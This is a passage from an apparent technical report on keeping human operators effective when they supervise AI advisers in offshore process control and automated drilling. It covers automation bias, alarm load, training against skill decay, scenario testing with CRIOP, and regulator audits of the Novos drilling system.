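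In a study by Mishra and colleagues, an AI based its advice on photographs and technical specifications, and some participants also saw what it had concluded from each. Seeing the two conclusions made people follow the advice more often when the conclusions agreed, but made no difference when they conflicted. The AI was equally accurate in both situations by design, so agreement was no reason for extra trust, though it may well be in a real system. It is more worrying that participants neglected the conflicts, because a conflict should prompt an operator to check the instruments. The researchers suggest showing the separate conclusions only when they conflict, and explaining what the conflict means for the system's reliability.

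Prose explanations may be especially persuasive. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier experiments in which people believed long, plausible explanations without checking their accuracy or logic. It proposes giving supporting explanations only when the user's trust is low, which would require software that can estimate trust. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026), on decision support for industrial tasks, cites studies that link both elaborate explanations and harder tasks to greater over-reliance. Pharmer and colleagues, however, found that people followed the aid less on harder problems. Their participants got a score after every turn and could see the aid fail, feedback that control room operators seldom get.

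Expertise gives only limited protection against wrong AI suggestions. In the tutoring task of *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors made the wrong decision in 66 per cent of the cases where the AI showed a wrong label, compared with 75.5 per cent for laypeople. When the AI gave written reasoning, the two groups no longer differed significantly. Both groups did better on these questions without an AI suggestion.

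None of these experiments involved a running process, where operators can check a prediction against readings such as valve positions. An explanation that cites a measurement might help operators more than one that only gives reasons for a conclusion. For example, an operator can check "Expecting more liquid because the flow from well 3 has risen by 20 per cent" against the flow reading, but "conditions favour a lower level" doesn't identify a measurement to check.

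### What deserves an alarm

Three documents set out most of current alarm practice. EEMUA 191 is the British guide behind the ten-minute rule of thumb, ISA-18.2 is an American standard, and IEC 62682 is its international counterpart. Under all three, a condition qualifies for an alarm only if the operator must respond to it within a limited time. Before adding an alarm, the company should write down the likely cause, the consequence of doing nothing, the correct response and the time available. If nobody can name a response, the message should be shown some other way. ISA-18.2 uses the word "alert" for a condition that the operator may need to evaluate when time allows.

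The priority of an alarm depends on how serious the consequence is and how soon the operator must act. The usual target is about 80 per cent low priority, 15 per cent medium and 5 per cent high, because a high-priority alarm loses its meaning if it sounds all the time. At the separator, the company might sort its messages as follows:

| Message | Required response | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Level above 85 per cent and inlet still open | Trigger the shutdown by hand at once | High-priority alarm |
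| Level above 70 per cent | Cut back a well within minutes | Medium-priority alarm |
| Outlet valve more than 80 per cent open | Find the cause within an hour or two | Low-priority alarm |
| AI has lost the signal from one well | Check the forecast before using it | Alert |
| AI has lowered the set point to 47 per cent | None | Mark on the level trend |
| A different set point could raise production by 1 per cent | None within a set time | Daily report |

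ISA-18.2 classes an average of about six alarms an hour per operator as very likely acceptable and about 12 as the maximum manageable. Johnsen and Park apply the figure of six to high-priority alarms, but in the standard it covers alarms of every priority. Both figures are rules of thumb from industrial experience, not thresholds at which performance suddenly drops.

An average alarm rate can also hide floods. A day with 144 alarms averages six an hour, even if 100 of them arrive within ten minutes. Under ISA-18.2, a flood begins when an operator gets more than ten alarms in ten minutes and ends when the rate falls below five in ten minutes. The plant should spend less than 1 per cent of its time in flood. That still allows about seven hours a month, probably when the operator most needs to think.

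### Twelve notices an hour

Suppose the separator meets the target of six alarms an hour, and the supplier then adds an AI adviser that issues 12 notices an hour. The operator now gets 18 messages an hour, or one every three minutes and 20 seconds, which is 50% more than the manageable maximum. Because the supplier classes the adviser's messages as notices, not alarms, the alarm statistics still show six an hour and full compliance.

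If each message takes three minutes to deal with and messages arrive at random, adding 12 AI notices an hour to six alarms raises the chance that another message interrupts the operator from 26 to 59 per cent. The total time matters even more. The six alarms take 18 minutes of every hour. A proper check of an AI recommendation took five minutes in the earlier example, so checking all 12 would take the whole hour. In the remaining 42 minutes, the operator can check at most eight, which leaves two minutes to watch the process. The operator will skip some notices, so the company should decide beforehand which ones can be skipped.

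The table compares four ways to reduce the load. It assumes that the 12 notices concern four events, with three notices each, that two of the 12 are urgent, and that three repeat an active alarm. It also assumes that half of the conditions clear by themselves within five minutes.

| Remedy | What happens to the notices | Interruptions an hour, with alarms | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge | One notice for each event | 10 | A second fault disappears into the notice about the first |
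| Rank | Only the urgent ones interrupt; the rest wait in a list | 8 | The ranking is wrong, or nobody reads the list |
| Delay | Each waits five minutes and lapses if the condition clears | 12 | The delay uses up the time to respond |
| Suppress | Those that repeat an active alarm stay hidden | 15 | The operator takes silence to mean that all is well |

Delaying a notice is most dangerous when problems develop fast. At 4 percentage points a minute, the level goes from 65 per cent to the shutdown limit in five minutes, so the notice would arrive with the shutdown. Delay is acceptable for a slow condition such as a gradual loss of pump efficiency. Suppressing notices increases automation bias. If the company does suppress them, the screen should show how many are hidden and bring them back after a fixed time.

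The company should merge notices before ranking them. If one of the four merged notices an hour is urgent enough to interrupt the operator, the operator gets seven interruptions an hour in total, or one every eight or nine minutes. Merging could hide a new problem, so a notice should reappear as new whenever a measurement outside the original pattern changes. During the sand blockage, for example, the system should not merge a notice about falling outlet capacity into one about extra liquid from a well.

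These remedies should apply only to the AI's notices. The AI must not be able to merge, rank, delay or hide the alarms meant to catch its errors. A company can filter ordinary alarms too, which helped participants handle the alarm flood in the formaldehyde experiment, but it should do so with fixed rules in the control system.

The AI also has to warn operators when it is degraded and its information may be wrong, as Markussen and colleagues recommend. Software that has crashed can't send a warning, so the control system should check that the AI is still sending fresh values and raise an alarm if they stop.

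### Keeping the operator active

*Show me the evidence* (2026) divides the remedies for over-reliance into two groups. The first helps people understand the system through explanations or statements of how certain it is, and has the weaknesses already described. The second makes people consider the evidence themselves. It includes cognitive forcing, in which the interface makes users think before they can accept an answer, and evaluative AI, which sets out the evidence for and against several options without recommending one.

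The simplest form of cognitive forcing is to ask the operator for a prediction before showing the AI's answer. At the separator, the operator would choose a pressure set point or draw the expected level for the next ten minutes before seeing the AI's forecast. Afterwards the screen could plot both against what happened. Predicting first should counteract the passive processing that Endsley and Kiris blamed for the loss of situation awareness.

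Some evidence suggests that this works. *To Trust or to Think* (2021), by Zana Buçinca and colleagues, compared three kinds of cognitive forcing with ordinary explanations in an online nutrition experiment with 199 participants. In the cognitive forcing designs, people either decided before they saw the AI's suggestion, waited for it, or had to ask for it. They accepted wrong advice less often than people who received an ordinary explanation. But they gave the worst ratings to the designs that worked best, and people who enjoy demanding thinking benefited the most. Mishra and colleagues also describe the effect as less over-reliance in exchange for more effort.

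Nobody seems to have tested prediction prompts on process operators over months of shifts. An operator who has to predict the level every ten minutes may soon type "50" without looking, just to clear the prompt. Operators may also defend their predictions against better advice. Asking less often should reduce careless answers and would also save time. At a minute each, predictions for all 72 recommendations in a shift would take 72 minutes, compared with six minutes for six well-chosen ones.

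Evaluative AI would suit the search for a cause. When the level rises, the screen could list possible causes, such as a surge from the wells, a blocked outlet or a faulty sensor, with the measurements for and against each. Staff at Enbridge's control centre stayed with one explanation for 17 hours, and such a list would at least have kept showing a leak as a possibility. But a list takes longer to read than a recommendation, and it will omit any cause the developers didn't think of.

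Another approach is to make the operator's own checking easier, without adding compulsory work. Saghafian and colleagues relay a recommendation that the system save the operator's starting point when they investigate an anomaly, so that they can easily return to normal operation. Operators should also be able to build their own trend screens and set temporary alerts, as the nuclear operators did when they "finished the design" of their control rooms. However, these features don't prompt an operator who has stopped checking to start again.

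For the separator, the company could ask the operator for a prediction whenever they change the pressure and at two random times in each six-hour watch. The prompts should stop once the level passes 65 per cent. If the level is rising at 1.5 points a minute, the operator has only 0.3 minutes to spare, so taking a minute to answer a question would make the response too late.

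## Training operators to catch errors and keep their skills

A good screen can show the separator operator that the outlet is losing capacity, but the operator still has to recognise what that means and know what to do. Those abilities come from training and practice, and they fade without practice. As Bainbridge argued, automation takes away the daily practice that operators need for the tasks it leaves them. A company that installs an AI system therefore has to replace some of that practice.

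### The process, the AI and manual control

Operators need to know how the process behaves, know how and when the AI fails, and be able to run the process without the AI. A company should train these three abilities separately because each protects against a different problem.

Knowledge of the process helps operators avoid wrong conclusions about the plant and judge advice. In *Cognitive Readiness*, a presentation on control-room training, Kluge (2016) says operators must understand the principles behind advanced control and optimisation software because they have to validate its proposals before accepting or rejecting them.

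Operators who know when the AI tends to fail are better protected against complacency and automation bias because they know which answers to check. In the earlier example, the separator's AI had no training data on wells that restart after standing idle for more than two days. An operator who knows this can check the forecast carefully on nights when such a well restarts and spend less time on it otherwise.

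Operators who can run the process by hand can keep it going without the AI. If an operator switches the AI off because of a suspicious forecast, somebody has to choose every set point until the supplier fixes the fault. An operator who doubts they can do that will probably also hesitate to switch the AI off.

### Being told about failures and meeting them

Warning operators that an AI can fail does not seem to change their behaviour much. Dietrich Manzey, Elin Bahner and a colleague tested this with the simulated spacecraft life-support system described earlier. They told all trainees that the diagnostic aid could fail, and also gave some of them false diagnoses during training. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey write that trainees who had met false diagnoses later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly than those who had only been warned.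 This exposure reduced complacency but did not remove it, and the trainees who still accepted a false diagnosis tended to be those who checked least.

The trainees who had seen false diagnoses did not look at the process more often while the aid reported no fault. Bahner and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment, in which the aid missed faults during training instead of misdiagnosing them. They recruited 24 engineering students and excluded one. The students first learned to find and repair faults by hand in a four-hour session. On another day they practised with the aid on ten faults, and were all told that it might fail and that they should cross-check it. For half of the students, the aid missed two of the ten faults, and the experimenter told them afterwards how well they had detected faults.

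Everyone then worked with the aid for 100 minutes. It handled the first nine faults correctly, missed the tenth and the thirteenth, and misdiagnosed the fourteenth, which was the last.

| Measure | Only heard the warning | Also met missed faults in training |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute while the aid reported no fault | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Overlooked the tenth fault | 80 per cent | 18 per cent |
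| Overlooked the thirteenth fault | 22 per cent | 18 per cent |
| Relevant readings checked after a diagnosis | About 60 per cent | About 60 per cent |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | About 74 per cent | About 74 per cent |

The percentages for the tenth fault are consistent with 8 of 10 people in one group and 2 of 11 in the other. Groups this small make the percentages imprecise, but a difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance.

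People who are only warned about failures learn that they are possible, but not how often they happen or what they look like. By the time the aid missed the tenth fault, the students who had only heard the warning had seen it get all 19 earlier faults right, so checking had never revealed an error. After that one failure, they did almost as well as the other students. In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey varied how long people used an aid before it failed, and also found that failures had the stronger effects. Operators will learn something from a first failure wherever it happens, so it is much better for them to experience it in a simulator than in a live plant.

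However, the lesson did not carry over from one function of the aid to another. Experiencing faults that the aid missed made people watch the process more closely, but did not stop them from following a wrong diagnosis. A fifth of those who followed it had opened every reading they needed to prove it wrong. This agrees with *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, which concludes that training does not prevent automation bias. Training should therefore expose the separator's operators to a failure of each AI function, including a wrong forecast, a poor level set point and a missing alert. They also need practice in working out what contradictory readings mean.

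The experiments leave two questions open. The students were tested on the same day as the training, so nobody knows whether the effect lasts for months of shifts. An aid that misses two faults in ten is also far less reliable than a real one should be, and operators who get used to it in the simulator may challenge the AI too often when they return to the plant. If the AI made 72 recommendations per shift, a rise in needless challenges from 1 to 5 per cent would add about three per shift. The instructor should tell operators the real error rate, as far as it is known, and explain that the simulator exaggerates it.

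### How quickly a start-up procedure fades

Annette Kluge and Barbara Frank compared four short refreshers in *Counteracting skill decay* (2014). In two experiments, they taught 68 participants each time to start up a simulated wastewater plant, a fixed sequence of 11 steps. According to Kluge's presentation, the refresher took 20 minutes and came a week after the training, and the final test followed a week later. Control groups had no refresher.

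In one experiment, people either practised the start-up again or were tested on carrying it out. Both refreshers preserved the skill, although people who had taken the test found the later start-up more demanding. In the other experiment, people either rehearsed the steps without operating the plant or answered questions about the procedure. They remembered the procedure but carried it out moderately worse than before. Operators may therefore score well on an online refresher quiz even though their ability to carry out the procedure has declined.

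In *Is there one best way to support skill retention?*, Frank and Kluge (2018) repeated the comparison with 240 students and three versions of the start-up. The refresher again came after one week and the test after two. The table shows the percentage of possible mistakes the students made.

| Start-up | End of training | No refresher | Rehearsal without the plant | One test run | Four practice runs |
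|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps in a fixed order | 11–22 | 53 | 42 | 39 | 26 |
| Some steps depend on a reading | 13–25 | 67 | 60 | 60 | 35 |
| Two sequences at once | 20–27 | 64 | 43 | 48 | 35 |

Without a refresher, people made more than half of the possible mistakes after two weeks. Comparing this with the training figures exaggerates the loss somewhat, because the training figures come from each person's best attempt and the later ones from the first attempt. Practice gave the best result in every row, but repetition may explain the difference, because the practice group had four runs with the manual while the test group had one run without it. Frank and Kluge still suggest that a test run may be the most worthwhile refresher because it takes less time, but both kinds of refresher took about 30 minutes in their experiments.

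Normal work does not seem to replace refreshers. Kluge describes another experiment in which some people returned for 20 minutes of routine operation in each of two weeks between training and test. She concludes that normal operation alone does not keep people ready for rare tasks such as a start-up. Many quiet shifts on the separator may therefore do little to prepare an operator for a blocked outlet.

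All of these participants were novices, and the gaps lasted weeks. *Factors Influencing Attenuating Skill Decay in High-Risk Industries* (2022), a review of 58 studies, covers a wider range of gaps, from less than a week to three years, averaging 17 weeks. It concludes that any refresher is better than none and that experience slows the loss of skill but doesn't stop it. People forget procedures with many steps in a required order especially fast. The review gives no basis for choosing between a refresher every month and one every six months, so any interval in a training plan is largely a matter of judgement.

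### What airline pilots kept and lost

Experienced people may lose some skills and keep others. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) put 16 airline pilots, who averaged almost 18,000 flying hours, in a Boeing 747 simulator and took away parts of the automation. Most could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand reasonably well, even though few had practised this without any aids.

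The pilots had more trouble keeping track of the flight. Navigating without the flight management computer, only one of the 16 completed the arrival, the approach and the climb away from the runway without a significant error. Seven misjudged where they had to break off the approach. They knew how to work the older navigation equipment, but failed to consult the chart, establish where they were and work out what came next.

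Casner and colleagues also made instruments fail with the warnings switched off. When one altimeter began to lag, all 16 pilots said something was wrong, but only 11 compared it with the other altimeters, and 12 strayed from their assigned altitude. Pilots who said they had practised such problems in training did no better. Casner and colleagues suggest that airlines may rehearse only a few familiar failures, which is a good reason to vary the errors in a simulator.

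The researchers had no earlier measurements of the same pilots, so they can't prove that these skills had declined. Still, the pilots reported thorough early training in navigation and no recent practice. Those whose thoughts wandered more during the flights made more navigation errors (correlation of 0.56). This may mean that following what the automation does preserves some skill, or that attentive pilots are better at both following the automation and navigating.

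Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, cite a similar case from medicine. After hospitals introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopy, the share of examinations in which doctors working without it found growths fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. The study was observational, so changes in the patients or in the doctors' effort could explain part of the fall.

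A control room operator has little hand-eye skill to lose, since entering a set point is easy. Without the AI, the operator has to know the state of the process, remember what comes next and decide which instrument to believe. Almost all of this work resembles the tasks the pilots were weak at, so training time should go mostly to diagnosis. A driller who steers machinery with joysticks has more hand-eye skill, which is durable, but needs just as much practice in recognising a kick. Plant operators also have an advantage over pilots because they often have more time and can ask a colleague for advice, which the copilot in the experiment was told not to offer.

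### Manual running on a live plant

The company in the example already has each separator operator set the level by hand for an hour after taking over the process screens. Regulators in other industries also require recent practice. Gan and Gan report that a licensed reactor operator in the United States must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts per quarter to keep active status, and that an airline pilot needs three take-offs and landings within 90 days. A rule that counts shifts would do little to maintain the separator operators' skills, because they could satisfy it by watching the AI. The company should count the hours each operator runs the separator by hand and the faults each one handles.

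Running the platform manually for practice reduces production. Suppose the platform produces 10,000 barrels a day and the AI's set points account for 1 per cent of that, or 100 barrels. Two hours of manual running in each twelve-hour shift would then reduce output by about 17 barrels a day. A mistake that shuts the platform down for six hours would lose 2,500 barrels, as much as 150 days of practice. Whether the practice is worthwhile therefore depends mostly on whether it causes shutdowns.

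The company can limit that risk by allowing manual running only when the wells are steady, the shutdown sensors are working and the second operator is free to help. But the operator learns least about faults under these conditions. Live practice can give the operator a feel for the vessel and a habit of predicting its behaviour, but practising for rare faults requires a simulator. On a drilling rig, even more of the training has to take place in a simulator, because the driller often has no automatic shutdown to stop a mistake.

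Companies will be tempted to cut manual practice as the AI improves. Gan and Gan use a mathematical model to show why. In their illustration, an organisation weighs errors against the cost of practice. With an excellent automated checker, it stops routine practice. It catches 99.3 per cent of errors while the checker works, but only 21.5 per cent when the checker first fails. With a poorer checker, it keeps practising, and catches 86.8 per cent while the checker works and 75 per cent when it first fails. The numbers are invented, but the incentive is real enough that managers should set minimum practice hours before the AI has built up a good record.

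Retraining people after the AI has failed takes too long. In another of Gan and Gan's examples, people lose 10 per cent of their skill each period, and new training takes four periods to have an effect. By the fourth period they have had three of these 10 per cent losses, so they need to start with 1 ÷ 0.9³, or 1.37, times the minimum skill level.

### Simulators with an autonomous system inside

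A useful simulator for the separator has to include both the AI and the vessel, and let an instructor make either fail. Suppliers have begun to build such simulators for other offshore work. Marine Technology News' *SeaBot Maritime, GRi Simulations and Frontier Robotics Feature Human-AI Autonomous Maritime Training* (2026) describes one for remotely operated vehicles (ROVs), the uncrewed submersibles that inspect underwater structures. The UK government's AI Security Institute funded the project, and King's College London led the academic side.

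The simulator reproduces an inspection of an offshore wind farm. It places corrosion, damaged cables and other defects at random, so trainees can't memorise a mission. Frontier Robotics connected its own navigation software to the simulator. An instructor can degrade the autopilot, disable a camera or worsen the sea conditions while the trainee decides whether to intervene. These features suit failure-exposure training well. The supplier's own software is especially useful because an imitation may fail in different ways from the product that operators will supervise.

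SeaBot Maritime's chief executive goes much further, saying the project demonstrated for the first time that "one operator can safely and effectively oversee multiple ROVs". The article doesn't give the number of operators or vehicles, the rate of missed faults or the response times. SeaBot Maritime also has a financial interest in the claim, because it is turning the platform into commercial training courses. Supervising several vehicles is also much easier when they all work than when two fail at once. The simulator is a promising place to train, but the staffing claim remains untested until the partners publish results.

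A process company may not need anything as elaborate. The review of 58 studies found that making a simulator require the same thinking as the real task matters more than making it look like the real equipment. For the separator, a model of the vessel, a copy of the AI and the ordinary displays would probably be enough.

### A year for two operators

If seven pairs of operators share the platform's 730 twelve-hour shifts a year, each pair works about 104. A yearly programme for one pair could look like this:

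| Activity | How often | What the evidence supports | What is judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator session for both operators, four hours | Every three months | Carrying out a procedure preserves it better than rehearsing it without the plant | The interval and the length |
| Injected AI errors during that session | At least one for each function of the AI over the year | People check more after meeting a failure, but mainly the function that failed | The number of errors, and how long the effect lasts |
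| One rare procedure on the simulator, 30 minutes | In each of the eight months without a session | A refresher this short reduced mistakes when it came after one week | Stretching one week to a month |
| Level set points by hand on the live plant | One hour per operator per shift | Little; routine running alone does not preserve rare skills | Nearly everything, so the company treats it as a trial |
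| Retraining on a new version of the AI, 90 minutes | Before each update, perhaps twice a year | No direct evidence | Everything |

Apart from the manual running, this takes 23 hours a year per operator, less than 2 per cent of their working time. If the company can't spare that much time, it should shorten the sessions before cutting any, because the review found that people retain complex skills better when training is spread out.

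Kluge recommends that a scenario begin with a briefing in the form of a shift handover, and that difficulty increase from routine work to familiar but rare tasks and then to ambiguous faults. In a session at the separator, the pair could first restart a well with a correct forecast. In the next scenario, the forecast leaves out a second well that is about to restart, and the operators have to notice that the measured flow is higher than forecast. Then sand begins to block the outlet while the AI is out of service. The operators swap roles between scenarios, and in some scenarios nothing goes wrong, so that they also practise not overriding good advice.

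The debriefing should establish which reading first revealed the problem, who saw it and what they thought it meant. The two operators train together because teams lose coordination over time, in addition to what each member forgets. The review found no studies of refreshers for teams on complex tasks, so the recommendation to train together is also a judgement.

Trainers should inject errors only in the simulator. If the company planted false forecasts on the live plant, an operator could act on one and cause a disturbance. Operators might also mistake a real error for an exercise.

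Before an update, the supplier can run the old and new versions on recorded data from nights the operators remember and show them where the two disagree. Operators need to know which weaknesses the update has fixed and which it has introduced, or they will keep checking in the wrong places. They should then catch at least one of the new version's errors in the simulator before they supervise it. A small update that changes no set points might need only a note at handover, but someone other than the supplier should decide that.

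### Problems that training can't solve

Training does not remove the vigilance decrement, the decline in attention over a long watch. An operator who caught every error injected during training still has to watch a process for six hours while almost nothing happens. Bahner and colleagues tested people for only 100 minutes, with a fault every seven minutes on average and other tasks in between, so their study does not show how well training works over a long, quiet watch. Breaks and changes of role are more likely to help during such a watch than more training.

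Nor can training supply information that the screen lacks, such as an independent reading that would expose a faulty level sensor.

Training can shorten only some steps of the response. Suppose practice cuts the time the separator operator needs to notice a rising level from two minutes to one, and the time to understand it from five minutes to two. The total falls from 13 minutes to nine, which is a large improvement when the level rises by 1.5 points a minute. At 4 points a minute, the operator has only five minutes. The remaining steps take six, so even someone who noticed and understood the problem instantly would be too late.

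## Testing the arrangement and auditing it in operation

The separator company now has a division of tasks, new alarms, a holding state and a training plan, but all of them depend on assumptions about what operators will do. For example, the 13 minutes that the operator needs to deal with a rising level is an estimate. Before start-up, the company has to find out whether its crews catch the AI's errors in time. It has to keep checking during operation, because the software, the plant and the crews all change. The cheapest first test is to talk through a scenario around a table.

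### Talking a scenario through with CRIOP

The Norwegian research institute SINTEF publishes a method for this called CRIOP (Crisis Intervention and Operability analysis), which first came out in 1990. *CRIOP* (Johnsen, Thieme and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to AI, remote operation, meaningful human control and the control of several facilities from one room. Operators, designers and managers meet for two to five days, and the whole analysis usually takes 10 to 30 working days.

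The group first works through checklists on matters such as alarms, responsibilities, procedures and training. The checklists compare the control room with good practice and mostly describe work as the designers imagine it. The group then examines how people would really handle two or three scenarios. Johnsen and colleagues want scenarios in which several barriers fail and the operator's actions decide the outcome. The participants must also accept each scenario as possible, which is easier if something similar has happened elsewhere.

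Their own worked example moves an accident from a condensate separator to an oil separator, and it adapts easily to the invented platform. Suppose that oil leaves the separator through pump A, with pump B on standby:

| Time | Actor | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 18.30 | Technician | Removes a valve beside pump B and closes the opening with a temporary flange |
| 19.00 | Day shift | Hands over without mentioning the work |
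| 02.10 | Pump A | Stops because of high vibration |
| 02.11 | Process operator | Sees the level rising |
| 02.12 | AI | Forecasts that the level will return to 50 per cent once pump B is running |
| 02.13 | Process operator | Starts pump B |
| 02.14 | Temporary flange | Leaks oil |
| 02.16 | Second operator | Finishes a phone call about a supply boat and finds the open work permit |

In the workshop, the group plots these events in a STEP (Sequentially Timed Events Plotting) diagram on a large sheet of paper, with a row for each actor and time running from left to right. Arrows show what caused what, and for each arrow the group asks whether the earlier event was enough by itself to cause the later one. The leak required both the starting of pump B and the missing valve, so two arrows lead to it.

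For every event that involves an operator, the group then asks about perception, understanding and projection. When the operator started pump B, the permit contradicted the forecast, but it was on the second operator's screen. The operator would probably have trusted the forecast over the permit, because the forecast appears beside the level and is usually right. The operator could have cut back a well instead. At 1.5 percentage points a minute, the shutdown was still about 23 minutes away, which was ample time to check the permit, but nothing prompted the operator to do so.

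The group records each weak point with a recommendation, a responsible person and a deadline. Here the control system could prevent a pump from starting while a permit is open on its pipework, and the AI could stop treating every standby pump as available. Johnsen and colleagues include a similar lock in their example but rate it as less important than clearer alarm texts. The lock seems more important, since only it prevents the leak when nobody thinks to check. They also suggest letting participants vote on priorities, but a group that votes may well prefer to fix a daily annoyance before a rare danger.

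Participants in a tabletop exercise know that the scenario contains a problem and have plenty of time to think about it. They can discover that the permit is hard to find, but not how many crews would look for it during a night shift.

### Running the scenarios with real crews

The company needs a simulator to test the arrangement. It should choose the scenarios and write the pass criteria before anyone tries them. If it writes the criteria afterwards, it will be tempted to set them at whatever the crews achieved. It should then run the scenarios with the crews who will do the job. Engineers from the supplier are poor substitutes because they know how the AI fails.

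At least one scenario should contain a wrong but plausible output from the AI, and one a silent failure, in which the AI stops working properly without any sign of a fault. These are the tests for the separator:

| Scenario | Detection | Diagnosis | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The forecast shows steady flow although a well is restarting after three days, and the level rises by 1 point a minute | The crew questions the forecast before the level passes 65 per cent | Names the measured flow as evidence | Cuts back a well within 17 minutes of 65 per cent |
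| The AI sends the same forecast again and again with a new time stamp | The crew notices that the forecast no longer changes | Identifies the AI as the cause, not the wells | Switches the AI off before using the forecast to set the pressure |
| Sand blocks the outlet | The crew responds to the valve alarm | Recognises the loss of outlet capacity | Cuts back a well before the level reaches 65 per cent |
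| The AI loses its connection as the level rises by 4 points a minute | The crew notices that the holding state has started | Finds the source of the extra liquid | Cuts back a well within 14 minutes of 65 per cent |
| Nothing goes wrong | No false report of a fault | None needed | None |

The time limits are the 20 minutes available at 1 point a minute, minus three minutes for the process lag. In the fourth scenario, the limit is another three minutes shorter because of a one-minute delay before the holding state starts.

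The second scenario tests a weakness in the company's own design. The control system raises an alarm if the AI stops sending fresh values, but it counts a repeated forecast with a new time stamp as fresh.

Crews should face these problems under ordinary conditions, with the second operator busy on the phone and some of the runs at night. Johnsen and colleagues also recommend considering what happens when one operator is missing. To see what the crew knows, the company can ask SAGAT or SPAM questions, which SART ratings can't replace. It should ask them in separate runs from those it times, because the questions affect the work.

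Even with these precautions, people in a simulator expect trouble. A few hours of uneventful running before the fault will help, but the company should still expect worse performance on a quiet night in the real control room.

The test also goes out of date as the software changes. According to the Petroleum Safety Authority Norway's (renamed Havtil in 2024) *Report of an audit of technology development* (2021), the automated drilling system on the rig Transocean Enabler had gone through about 300 large and small software changes since installation. For many of them, the auditors could not establish from documents or interviews how anyone had handled the operational risk.

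Since nobody can repeat a full test 300 times, the company could repeat the separator scenarios with wrong forecasts and silent failures whenever a change affects what the AI may do, which data it uses or what the operator sees. For smaller changes, the training plan's comparison of old and new versions may be enough. The company also needs to count the small changes, since 50 of them may together amount to a new system.

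### What ten successful crews prove

Suppose that ten crews face the wrong forecast and all of them catch it. If each crew has a probability *p* of catching it, the probability of ten successes is *p*¹⁰. The 95 per cent lower confidence bound is the value of *p* at which such a perfect result would occur only 5 per cent of the time:

*p*¹⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.74

If all ten crews catch the error, the company can be reasonably confident only that crews catch at least 74 per cent of such errors. If one of the ten misses it, that figure falls to about 61 per cent.

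The table gives the bound for other numbers of crews, together with the risk reduction factor it supports.

| Crews, all successful | Lower bound on detection (per cent) | Risk reduction factor |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 55 | 2.2 |
| 7 | 65 | 2.9 |
| 10 | 74 | 3.9 |
| 29 | 90 | 10 |
| 59 | 95 | 20 |

The company has seven crews, but it would need to test 29, with no misses, to demonstrate even the factor of 10 that industry standards allow for a human barrier, and that would cover only one kind of error. Testing each crew four times would give 28 results, but they wouldn't be independent, because a crew that has met the wrong forecast once will look for it the next time.

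Small tests are much better at exposing a bad design than at proving that a design is good. If a confusing screen misleads 30 per cent of crews, the chance that it misleads at least one of seven is 1 − 0.7⁷, or 92 per cent. If it misleads only 10 per cent, the chance is 52 per cent. The company should spend more time on a failed run than on the average score, because the failed run shows what to change. A safety case that relies on crews catching nine errors out of ten needs an automatic barrier behind them, whatever the test results.

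### Six years of automated drilling on trial

Havtil's audits show the problems that result when companies skip such tests. Its October 2021 audit of the rig Transocean Enabler found six nonconformities. Drillers told the auditors that they could sit in the operator's chair for three to six hours at a time, sometimes a whole shift, and that long sessions could affect their vigilance. There was no guidance on when to relieve them. The rig also used 28 performance indicators, nearly all concerned with speed, to measure individual operations in minutes and seconds.

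In March 2022 the regulator audited Askepott, another rig working for Equinor. The contractor KCA Deutag operated the rig, and its drillers used Novos, an automated drilling control system from the supplier NOV. PSA's *Report after audit of Equinor and KCA Deutag Askepott Oseberg South* (2022) lists seven nonconformities, covering technology qualification, screens, alarms, risk assessments, the handling of known nonconformities, procedures and training.

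Qualification means demonstrating that new technology meets the requirements under realistic conditions. Equinor at first treated Novos as an upgrade, and started qualification two months after signing the purchase contract. It relied on a factory test of software and hardware for the Johan Sverdrup field, but did not try the system there before extending it to other facilities. It also planned to evaluate Novos on the first three mobile rigs before going further, but never did. By then, contracts already required some drilling companies to use it.

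The consequences were visible in the driller's cabin, where Novos and the older control system showed the same information in different ways on separate screens. Novos sometimes did things the drillers didn't expect or stopped for reasons they couldn't identify. Some drillers described losing their "feel" for the well when they monitored more and drilled less, which is close to what Endsley and Kiris found in the laboratory.

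They switched to manual when in doubt or when Novos was too slow to meet the performance targets, so control often passed between them and Novos. On Transocean Enabler, by contrast, some people had said that the threshold for taking manual control was high. On both rigs, people knew little about the risk of changing mode. KCA Deutag had listed that risk for follow-up, but then cancelled the item.

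Alarms in Novos had been active for a long time without anyone acknowledging them. Some programs from other suppliers had no access to the alarm system, so the driller depended on a phone call from land to learn about a fault that mattered for safety. The courses were incomplete, and no one had set the skill level drillers had to reach. Drillers could go long periods without using the system, with no planned practice during that time.

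KCA Deutag had known about some of the problems with the screens since 2019. It closed the matter after the supplier promised improvements in later versions and referred to a CRIOP analysis the supplier had carried out. PSA found that KCA Deutag did not know what was in that analysis and couldn't get access to it.

The audit is strong evidence of what the companies had failed to do, since much of it comes from their own documents. The evidence about drillers' situation awareness is weaker because it consists of what people said in 14 interviews on one rig. The auditors did not measure how often drillers missed an error or how long they took to intervene.

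### The orders to Equinor and Vår Energi

In June 2022 the PSA ordered Equinor to draw up criteria for developing, testing and using Novos, and to show through qualification that it could meet the requirements (PSA, 2022). The deadline was 1 May 2023. Equinor also had to introduce temporary measures by 1 October 2022 to keep the drilling safe.

Havtil (2025) describes several meetings with Equinor, the last in September 2025, more than three years after the audit. At that meeting, Equinor confirmed that it had put Novos on several facilities and planned to add more. It also said that it had kept the software at technology readiness level 4, "ready for first use", its level at the time of the audit. Havtil called the use on further facilities a serious breach.

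On 19 December 2025, Havtil issued a new order. Equinor had to demonstrate that Novos could meet the requirements before introducing it at any more facilities, with a deadline of 1 June 2026. The order did not require Equinor to stop using Novos where it was already running. Havtil's notice does not record whether Equinor complied by the deadline.

Havtil audited the control room and driller's cabin at Johan Sverdrup in January 2026 and listed training in Novos as an improvement point, its term for a suspected breach that it can't confirm (Havtil, 2026). Training had been a confirmed breach on Askepott almost four years earlier, though with a different drilling contractor.

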